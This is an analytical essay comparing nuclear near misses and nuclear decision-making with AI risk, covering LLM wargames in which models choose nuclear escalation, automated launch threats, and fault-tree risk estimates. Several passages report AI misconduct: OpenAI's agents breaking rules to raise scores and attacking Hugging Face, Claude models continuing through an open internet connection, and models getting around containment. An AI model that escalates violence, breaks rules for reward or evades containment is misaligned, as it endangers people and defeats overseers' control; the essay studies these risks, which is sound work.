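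In one of these games, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's other all-out war also resulted from an accident, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. If a real war began like GPT-5.2's, an inquiry could blame a technical failure for the final escalation, but the leader's own choice would have brought the crisis to the point where a single accident could cause catastrophe.

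Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which people rated its answers and preferred harmless ones. If so, the training set a high threshold for nuclear use rather than a ban, and the prospect of certain defeat led the model to cross it. He acknowledges that he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training.

The models also made some familiar human mistakes. GPT-5.2 kept expecting opponents to be more restrained than they were. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but threatened a strategic strike on the same turn. Payne required the models to assess their own judgement every turn, much as McDermott wants leaders to do, but this did not reliably restrain them, even when they identified a possible bias. People may respond differently.

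### How far to trust the games

The deadline effect is large, but Payne did not test deadlines separately from the storylines that accompanied them. A leader whose regime is about to fall has reasons besides the deadline to take risks. Payne concedes this, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios for time pressure to be the likelier explanation. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

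The accident rule also pushed the results toward escalation. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only escalate a game, and only after it had reached the nuclear level. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Payne's totals for all-out war include GPT-5.2's two accidents, so his totals for tactical use may also include some. Real mishaps can also hold people back, as when a blocked stairway delayed the captain of B-59.

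Some of the aggression came from the instructions. Claude justified one strategic threat by citing "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman" because it treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns. But the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may partly have been playing the role it was given.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which only the language of the prompt changes. Each of nine models plays a country competing with a rival for a fictional resource called oranium, and makes a single decision after an identical history. The rest of the title, "Try Asking It in Japanese", implies that some languages produce fewer recommendations to strike. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet,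 refused to answer, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

Launching also carries little risk in that game, because only one country has nuclear weapons, and using them eliminates the opponent and ends the game. In Payne's games the opponent could retaliate, but nobody actually died, and one side had to win. A model that treats a wargame as a game may be interpreting its situation correctly. But officers who want real advice from a model may use much the same wording as researchers running a test.

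Payne had no human players, so he could compare his results only with history and theory. Lamparth and colleagues had human experts, but those experts faced no real stakes. The models also go out of date quickly. Since Payne's study, OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may not behave like GPT-5.2. A test that researchers could repeat on each new model would help. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is an attempt at one, with scenarios on escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

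The games are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. They are better evidence that a model can look safe in one setting and behave very differently in another, since one such reversal in Payne's study is enough to show that this can happen.

### Breaking the rules

In the journal *Survival* in 2026, Nathan Orlando made a different case for keeping people in charge. He argued that people's departures from procedure have been a safeguard, whereas a machine that follows its instructions perfectly will follow them even when they are wrong for the situation.

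Several of the nuclear cases support him. Petrov, by his own account, broke protocol by doubting the computer. Kennedy held back from the agreed attack after the loss of the U-2 over Cuba, and nearly all the Soviet command centres that received a false alert order ignored it.

Other departures did harm. The Soviet generals who shot down that U-2 had no approval from Moscow, and the supervisor in Hawaii departed from the drill's script. Most of the helpful departures were refusals to act, while the harmful ones were unauthorised actions. A sensible system would therefore make it easy to hold back and hard to act alone. In a nuclear force, though, holding back is also risky, because an officer who departs from procedure in this way might ignore a real warning.

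Language models also break rules, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 to get a better score. Petrov broke his because he doubted that the missiles existed, and Orlando's argument depends on that kind of disobedience. A designer who built a machine free to ignore bad orders would also have to trust it to recognise them.

The opposing argument is that automation could reduce fatigue, panic and misreading. A computer does not tire or faint from heat. A program that compared the Vincennes crew's reports with the ship's data could have flagged the discrepancy within seconds. In Hawaii, a simple check would have shown that the military had reported no attack. Automation would have helped less aboard B-59. A machine would not have panicked, but it would have had no more information than the crew about events on the surface.

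These examples favour using machines to check people's claims against the data, but they do not show that a machine would make better decisions about war. Payne's models could not feel panic, yet a deadline still made one of them much more aggressive. He suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack this restraint because they reason about nuclear war in the abstract. His other explanation is that, although nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, the record is short and the human taboo may be weaker than it looks.

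### Threats that no one can call off

Even if a machine would decide no better than a person, a leader might still want to let it decide whether to launch, because an enemy might find the threat easier to believe. Nixon feigned madness to make his threats more believable. A leader with an automated launch system would not need to pretend, because backing down would no longer be possible.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested this on more than 100 current members of the British parliament and more than 1,000 British citizens. In the 2030 scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while the rest read that humans controlled the weapons as usual.

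Automating the threat made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. It made the parliamentarians nine points more likely to favour backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the parliamentarians may have been less certain of their estimates, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this uncertainty made them cautious.

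That is possible, but the nine-point difference could also be due to chance. If about 50 parliamentarians read each version and the nine points are a simple difference between two shares, the margin of error would be roughly 20 points either way. The public result is much more reliable because the groups were about ten times larger. Both the parliamentarians and the public were also reacting to a description they had been told to accept. A real government would have to convince its enemies that the system existed without showing them the code, and they would know the government had a reason to bluff.

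Leaders might be tempted to automate nuclear launch if they fear that a first strike would kill them before they could retaliate, or that a war fought at machine speed would defeat their conventional forces too quickly. They might also be tempted if they are already losing and want a threat that forces the other side to stop. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders will resist, since few like to give up control, and they advise NATO countries never to build such a system.

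The Soviet Dead Hand is the usual precedent for automating nuclear launch, although it still left the launch decision to a person. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

With a system like the one in the survey, any sensor fault could start a war. In 1978, a Soviet computer mistook a Chinese test missile for an attack, but this did no harm because nothing fired in response. Detecting "an intervention" would be harder than detecting a missile, because a program would have to distinguish an invasion force from an exercise or a supply convoy. Schwartz and Horowitz point to other automated systems that caused serious harm when they failed, including the flight-control software behind the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

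They recommend threatening sanctions against any state caught building automated launch systems, and making nuclear forces better able to survive a first strike so that governments have less reason to want such systems. They also want a binding international ban, but admit that compliance might be impossible to verify.

### AI in nuclear command by late 2026

The publicly known uses of AI in nuclear command involve the information around a launch decision, not the decision itself. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Some nuclear work continues, such as protecting communications from hackers, but the department is mainly interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

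NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, gives a stronger warning. It describes AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a tool that the Pentagon bought for conventional war can still shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis, and the report about the Chinese ship came from ordinary intelligence work.

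In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call China's public agreement to this a valuable first step. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) reads it more broadly, to mean that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. The quoted words mention only the decision, so they might not stop a computer from passing the order on or selecting the targets. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the agreement as informal, and it covers only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

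The statement also covers only one of the five parts of nuclear command that Lin (2025) describes in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*. It covers deciding, but not monitoring the situation, planning, directing the forces or managing them from day to day. A state could keep its promise and still have AI do most of the monitoring and planning. A person would then choose among options that AI had prepared, based on evidence it had selected.

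### Accurate information and bad decisions

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that this arrangement could lead to one even if the AI made no errors, because AI can magnify weaknesses that people already have. One is psychic numbing, in which concern fails to grow with the number of victims. Another is a tendency to fix on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, and lose sight of distant effects such as ruined harvests.

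In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% among those told it would kill 2 million, a drop of only four points for twenty times as many deaths.

When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The casualty figures were clear, and participants had no reason to doubt them. The list of options changed their choices, and an AI that prepares options for a president would write such a list.

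The same result suggests a better use for AI. People were less numb to 2 million deaths when they were given a comparison, so a program could always show a proposed strike beside the alternatives, including continuing without nuclear weapons. But the experiment also shows that such a comparison can easily backfire. About three in ten people in it endorsed destroying a city when nothing was at stake for them, so some of the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons in Payne's games may also come from the hypothetical setting.

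Speed and volume add to the problem. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes the movement as a sign of preparation. Better detection gives the official more movements to worry about without making their meaning any clearer.

### What human control would require

NTI (2025), drawing on interviews with 32 experts, raised the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because AI can undermine the information that person relies on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. To have control in practice, a person needs enough time, some evidence that does not come from the AI, and the ability to refuse.

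If software saves analysts three minutes, the president gains that time only if commanders keep the same deadline. Giving up launch on warning would add far more time than any software could. NTI asks what control can mean once AI has shortened decision times so much that people must rely on it to keep up.

Independent evidence has to come by a separate route, as the direct sensor feeds did in 1980. If one AI model wrote two reports from the same data, the second should not raise officers' estimate of the chance of an attack, even if it was worded differently. Officers would need to know which reports share a source, and AI summaries can hide this.

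Officers need more than a formal right to be able to refuse. Petrov received a reprimand, and Harold Hering's question about the president's sanity ended his career. Commanders could include wrong AI advice in drills, record how often officers reject it, and make sure that nobody suffers for a reasonable refusal. If officers rarely rejected the wrong advice, that would be a warning sign even if they all had the authority to object.

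NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. AI weakens both assumptions, so a new review would have to begin by finding out where AI is in use, including in intelligence systems that nobody classes as nuclear. A government can conduct a review without negotiating with an adversary or publishing the results. This makes a review easier to start than a treaty, but outsiders may never learn whether it was thorough.

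## What the cases show when compared

The table compares twelve of the events described so far using the same four questions. It leaves out the wargames between language models, which were simulations, and the AI companies' decisions to race or pause, whose consequences nobody knows yet.

| Event | What started it | What let it grow | What stopped it | How close to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
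| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Leader: Khrushchev's secret deployment | Nuclear weapons in the hands of crews nobody could supervise | Both leaders' restraint; calmer officers on B-59 | The closest of the twelve |
| Nixon's secret alert, 1969 | Leader: a signal probably meant to look reckless | Commanders did not know its purpose | Nixon ended it; Moscow barely reacted | Distant, but two armed bombers nearly collided |
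| NORAD alarm, 1979 | Unknown: test data on live screens | Tests on a shared computer | Officers checked the sensors | Distant |
| NORAD alarms, 1980 | Machine: a failed chip | Line tests in the format of an attack warning | Officers checked the sensors | Distant |
| Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 | Machine: sunlight taken for missiles | A new and unreliable system | Petrov, and probably his superiors | Probably distant |
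| Hawaii alert, 2018 | Staff: an officer mistook a drill for an attack | One person could send the alert; no correction was ready | Staff, after 38 minutes | Hardly a nuclear near miss |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Staff: connectors left attached, then a launch | Safeguards that relied on the crew | Nothing stopped the missile; Pakistan held back | A real launch, with no warhead |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Machine: a chatbot's false answer | An analyst turned it into a trusted report | Someone checked the sources | Near an armed clash |
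| Minab school, 2026 | Staff: an outdated database entry | Haste and unconnected records | Nothing | More than 150 people killed |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Machine: learned rule-breaking | Staff let the tests continue | An unexplained shutdown; Hugging Face | A serious breach, far from catastrophe |
| Claude models, 2026 | Staff: an internet connection left open | Two models pressed on; no live monitoring | One model stopped itself | Small breaches |
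| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Machine: a badly balanced training reward | OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts | OpenAI withdrew the update | Far from catastrophe |

Machines started five of the events, staff started four and national leaders started two. Nobody established what put the test data on NORAD's screens in 1979. These totals depend on how far back the causes are traced. OpenAI chose the rewards that taught its agents to break rules, and the designers of the Soviet satellites misjudged how much sunlight would reach them. If every design and training choice were counted as a human cause, the five machine triggers could fall to one, the failed chip.

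People made almost all the events worse, though human weaknesses are easy to find in hindsight. In at least five of the twelve events, somebody had noticed the weakness beforehand. NORAD officers had asked for a separate test computer, Hawaii's planners knew they needed an "all clear" message, an analyst had recorded the changes at Minab, a security tool had alerted OpenAI, and GPT-4o's testers had felt that something was off. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is typical of disasters such as Chernobyl and Challenger, where people knew the hazards and did not act on them. The twelve events compared here support a weaker version of that claim.

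People also stopped or corrected eight of the twelve events, or nine if Hugging Face's part in ending the attack by OpenAI's agents counts. In three of them (1979, 1980 and the Chinese ship), they did so by going back to the original data. This count somewhat overstates their role compared with automatic safeguards. A person is usually the last safeguard, so an event becomes famous only after the automatic ones have failed. No one writes about the false signals that software rejects before any officer sees them.

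### Why "80% human error" is a poor statistic

Most accidents need several causes at once, so they do not divide into separate shares for each cause. A claim that human error causes 80% of accidents wrongly implies that the other 20% have some different cause.

In June 1980 a failed chip corrupted messages, and NORAD had no check that would have caught them. Either a working chip or a check would have prevented the false alarm. An engineer can therefore attribute all of the alarm to the chip, and a manager can attribute all of it to whoever left out the check. Both are correct, so the shares attributed to the two causes add up to 200%.

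Dividing the blame equally among the causes does not help, because each cause's share then depends on how many the investigator lists. If the list contains only the chip and the missing check, the chip gets half the blame. Adding the decision to send line tests in the format of an attack warning reduces the chip's share to a third, and adding the manager who approved the design reduces it to a quarter, though the accident is the same. Since there are people behind every device, an investigator who looks for longer will tend to assign more of the blame to people.

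The shares also don't help anyone choose a repair. Suppose a chip corrupts a message once in 10 years and a check misses 1 corrupted message in 100. A false alarm would then get through about once in 1,000 years. Halving either the chip's failures or the check's misses would halve that risk, so the sensible choice is whichever costs less.

Percentages make more sense when the same outcome can begin in separate ways. If 10 false alarms in a year began with broken chips and 30 with mistakes during tests, then 75% began with mistakes. An organisation that classifies its alarms by the same rule every year can learn something from a change in that figure. But the figure doesn't show what would have prevented the alarms.

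Kroll and colleagues go further, saying that some accidents have no single root cause and many happen while everything works as intended. One of their examples is an AI model that allocated extra care to seriously ill patients in the United States. It used the cost of past treatment as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model performed the calculation its developers had specified, and they had been actively concerned about bias.

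Blaming an accident on one cause can also protect those responsible for another. Kroll and colleagues recall that in 1965 Ralph Nader attacked the American car industry for diverting attention from the design of its cars by blaming crashes on reckless drivers. India's air force and Hawaii's emergency agency had similar reasons to blame individuals.

### What the record leaves out

Governments decide which nuclear near misses the public hears about. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a review for the British research institute Chatham House, warns that the known incidents may be only a small part of the total. Britain and the United States can look more accident-prone than other nuclear states because they publish more. Lewis and colleagues found no reported case of China nearly using nuclear weapons, and knew less about North Korea than about any other nuclear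 state. When a French and a British submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009, the French defence ministry first said its submarine had hit an object, probably a container.

Even the American record is incomplete. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, found that NORAD had apparently released no false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. A lack of recent reported American false alarms may therefore reflect secrecy as much as better equipment.

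Many of the remaining stories come from people who were there and survived, and they are easier to remember if they have a hero. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) includes one from John Bordne, an American missile operator on Okinawa during the Cuban crisis. Bordne says his base received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles. The crew became suspicious because the forces had not gone to the highest level of readiness, and the order was withdrawn when they questioned it. Others dispute his account. If historians accept such stories too readily, they will overestimate both the number of near misses and the part brave individuals played in ending them.

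A nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would have left nobody to study it. Suppose a world faces ten incidents, each with an even chance of ending civilisation. Only about 1 such world in 1,000 would survive, and its historians would see ten incidents and no catastrophe. Historians in a world where all ten incidents had been harmless would see the same record. Baum and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably higher than it appears from the record. Their argument applies best to the largest wars. A limited nuclear exchange would have left many witnesses, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence that the risk has not been enormous.

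### What the published numbers count

Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 and give a cause for each. The listed cause is plainly technical only for the American chip failure and the Soviet satellite alarm. The other 11 incidents are little evidence that people cause 85% of near nuclear use, because the researchers chose incidents in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use and deliberately left out accidents with the weapons themselves. In one such accident, in 1961, a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. According to Baum and colleagues, five of the six safety devices on one of the bombs failed.

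Five of the 13 labels also include "conflict escalation", which describes what happened but not whether anyone made an error. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the probability of nuclear use has been higher than people thought, but they do not estimate it. Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, has argued that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability of one kind of nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is retaliation. Their model excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

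Their method is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that can lead to an accident. The model multiplies probabilities along each route, because every step must happen, and adds the routes together. A false alarm must lead to a threat assessment conference, then to a missile attack conference with the president, and then to an order to launch. In simplified form:

launches per year = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

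The model repeats this calculation for calm periods and for crises. It also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country blames on the other, but ordinary false alarms affect the results far more.

The inputs vary greatly in quality. The best are American records for 1977 to 1983, when officers held 43 to 255 conferences a year about possible missile threats and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. The model assumes that Russia's alarms are about as frequent and that the rates have changed little since then. It uses a yearly chance of a severe crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% the most likely value because the Cuban crisis is counted as the only one in 50 years. It also assumes that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

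The chance that leaders would launch is the weakest input, because nobody has ever done it. For events with no known occurrences, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the cases that ended harmlessly. After n harmless cases, the average estimate is 1 ÷ (n + 2). They knew of only one case in which a leader had considered an immediate nuclear response to an alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average of 1 in 3. That seems very high, and Podvig doubts that Yeltsin considered such a response. His research also suggests that Soviet leaders planned to wait for an explosion before launching, whereas Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries might launch before one.

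The preprint's average estimate is a 2% chance of such a war each year, and its median is 0.9%. The 90% range runs from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold difference. About half the average risk comes from calm periods, so the average falls to 1% if leaders would never believe an alarm during them.

History does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out only annual risks above 8%, with 95% confidence. If the risk were 2% a year, the chance of going 37 years without one would be 47%.

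The model's comparisons between policies are probably more useful than its totals, since many of the doubtful inputs affect both sides of a comparison. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to resolve an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would roughly halve the median risk. The results still need care because harmless alarms count as evidence that the next one will be harmless. If there had been fewer alarms, the estimated danger from each would be higher.

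The engineer Martin Hellman insists that a probability of nuclear war means nothing without a period of time. A constant 1% chance a year, for example, gives a 63% chance of at least one war in a century. His 2008 model, as Baum and colleagues describe it, covers crises like the one in 1962. He assumed 0.06 dangerous events a year and a one-third chance that each becomes such a crisis. He put the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use at between 10% and 50%, and used the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a full-scale war between about once in 5,000 years and once in 200 years.

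Baum and colleagues tried to list every route to nuclear war and identified 14 routes and 60 historical incidents. They declined to give a probability because they thought any estimate would involve too much guesswork. The incidents include the nuclear attacks of 1945 and some episodes in which officials only studied nuclear options, so not all 60 were near misses. The researchers expect American incidents to be overrepresented.

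Two of the 14 routes are human error and technical faults in warning systems. Baum and colleagues classify the 1979 alarm as human error, based on the account of the training tape, and the 1980 alarm as a technical fault. They add that the two can be closely related because people maintain the equipment. In their scheme, a leader's attitudes affect how great a threat it takes for the country to use nuclear weapons. Irrational leadership is not a separate route, but an impaired or reckless leader could make several routes more dangerous at once.

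Counts of AI risks are a poorer measure of danger. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and frameworks. It classes each risk as "AI" if an AI system's decision or action causes it, "human" if a person's does, and "other" if the cause is different or unclear (MIT AI Risk Repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The percentage of risks in each class would show how often writers describe AI or people as the cause, not how often either causes harm.

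The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harmful events, also presents this classification. Applying it to events would be more informative than applying it to published worries, but events with shared causes would still be hard to classify. For example, OpenAI's agents decided to attack Hugging Face and people decided to restart the test, so a coder who had to choose one label would leave out one of these causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids this problem by including a category for people and AI together. Any count of incidents would still miss those that nobody noticed.

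### How much crises matter

A much simpler model than Barrett and colleagues' can show why the political situation matters so much. Suppose a country's leaders receive two false alarms a year and are in a crisis 1% of the time. The probability that they believe a given alarm and launch is 1 in 100,000 in calm times and 1 in 100 in a crisis. All these numbers are invented, and two alarms a year is probably too many, since no American false alarm is known to have reached a president.

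risk per year = 2 × [(0.99 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.00022

The total rate is about 0.00022 mistaken launches a year, or one in 4,500 years. Crises account for 0.0002 of that, about 91%, although they fill only 1% of the time.

| Change to the model | Risk per year | Share from crises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00022 | 91% |
| Half as many false alarms | 0.00011 | 91% |
| Half as much time in crisis | 0.00012 | 83% |
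| No crises at all | 0.00002 | 0% |
| Ten times as many alarms during a crisis | 0.0020 | 99% |
| Leaders believe 1 alarm in 10,000 in calm times | 0.0004 | 50% |

Perfect sensors would remove the entire risk of 0.00022, and an end to crises would remove 91% of it. The same risk could therefore be called entirely technical or 91% political, depending on which cause is considered.

The assumption that leaders believe alarms more readily in a crisis has some support. As the calculations about Petrov's alarm showed, the same warning is better evidence of an attack when an attack was already likely. NORAD's rules also made tension matter. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis, intelligence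 might already indicate an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Blair also reported that NORAD might treat an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have caused it.

False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis. Baum and colleagues point out that countries often hold more military exercises when tensions are high, and that an opponent can mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. If alarms came ten times as often during crises, the total risk in the simple model would be about nine times higher.

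The 91% figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. It falls to 50% if leaders in calm times believe 1 alarm in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and no one could distinguish those two rates using historical records. It would also fall to about 60% if severe crises filled only about 0.16% of the time, as Barrett and colleagues' inputs imply. The simple model supports the claim that short periods can account for much of the risk better than it supports any particular percentage.

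### Where nuclear weapons and AI differ

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only a handful of people in each can order their use. Each leader's judgement is therefore extremely important, but safeguards need to cover only a few posts. AI models, by contrast, have millions of users. The analyst who apparently set off the operation against the Chinese ship had no authority over any ship. Chin describes a more deliberate danger, in which a single attacker uses a capable model to help make a biological weapon. Most AI users can do much less harm than a president, but no government can supervise them all as closely as it supervises a missile crew.

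The cases also differ in time pressure. A leader who receives a missile warning has only minutes to decide and cannot recall a missile after launch. OpenAI had a clear alert two weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face and could have stopped the tests with little disruption, but it had difficulty noticing what was happening. Because nuclear warning systems sound a siren, the main danger in the American and Soviet cases was that someone would believe a false alarm. In the AI cases, people more often missed real failures, and Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months. AI systems also work fast enough to do a lot of damage before anyone looks.

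Engineers can replace a failed chip and explain what a message format will do, but an AI model learns much of its behaviour in training, and its developers may discover a particular behaviour only when it causes trouble. Thousands of copies of the same model can share that behaviour, so one copy is a poor check on another. A model's skill may also cause harm. Chin distinguishes risks in which a model fails at something people want from risks in which it succeeds at something they do not want. The chatbot's false report about the ship belongs to the first group, and the attack on Hugging Face to the second. A more capable model might make fewer mistakes like the chatbot's but become better at getting around its restrictions.

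Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as a wholly new kind of hazard. They think safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and equipment, and that developers focus too much on the model. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests and the overruling of testers at OpenAI support this view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit it less well, because ordinary components do not look for ways around the safeguards that contain them. But better management could have stopped those agents too, so the lessons from older disasters still apply.

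Nuclear warning systems had better independent checks than most AI systems do now. American officers could check NORAD's warnings against the sensors. By contrast, three AI companies relied on the same contractor to isolate their tests, and OpenAI's outside evaluators did not start work until November 2026.
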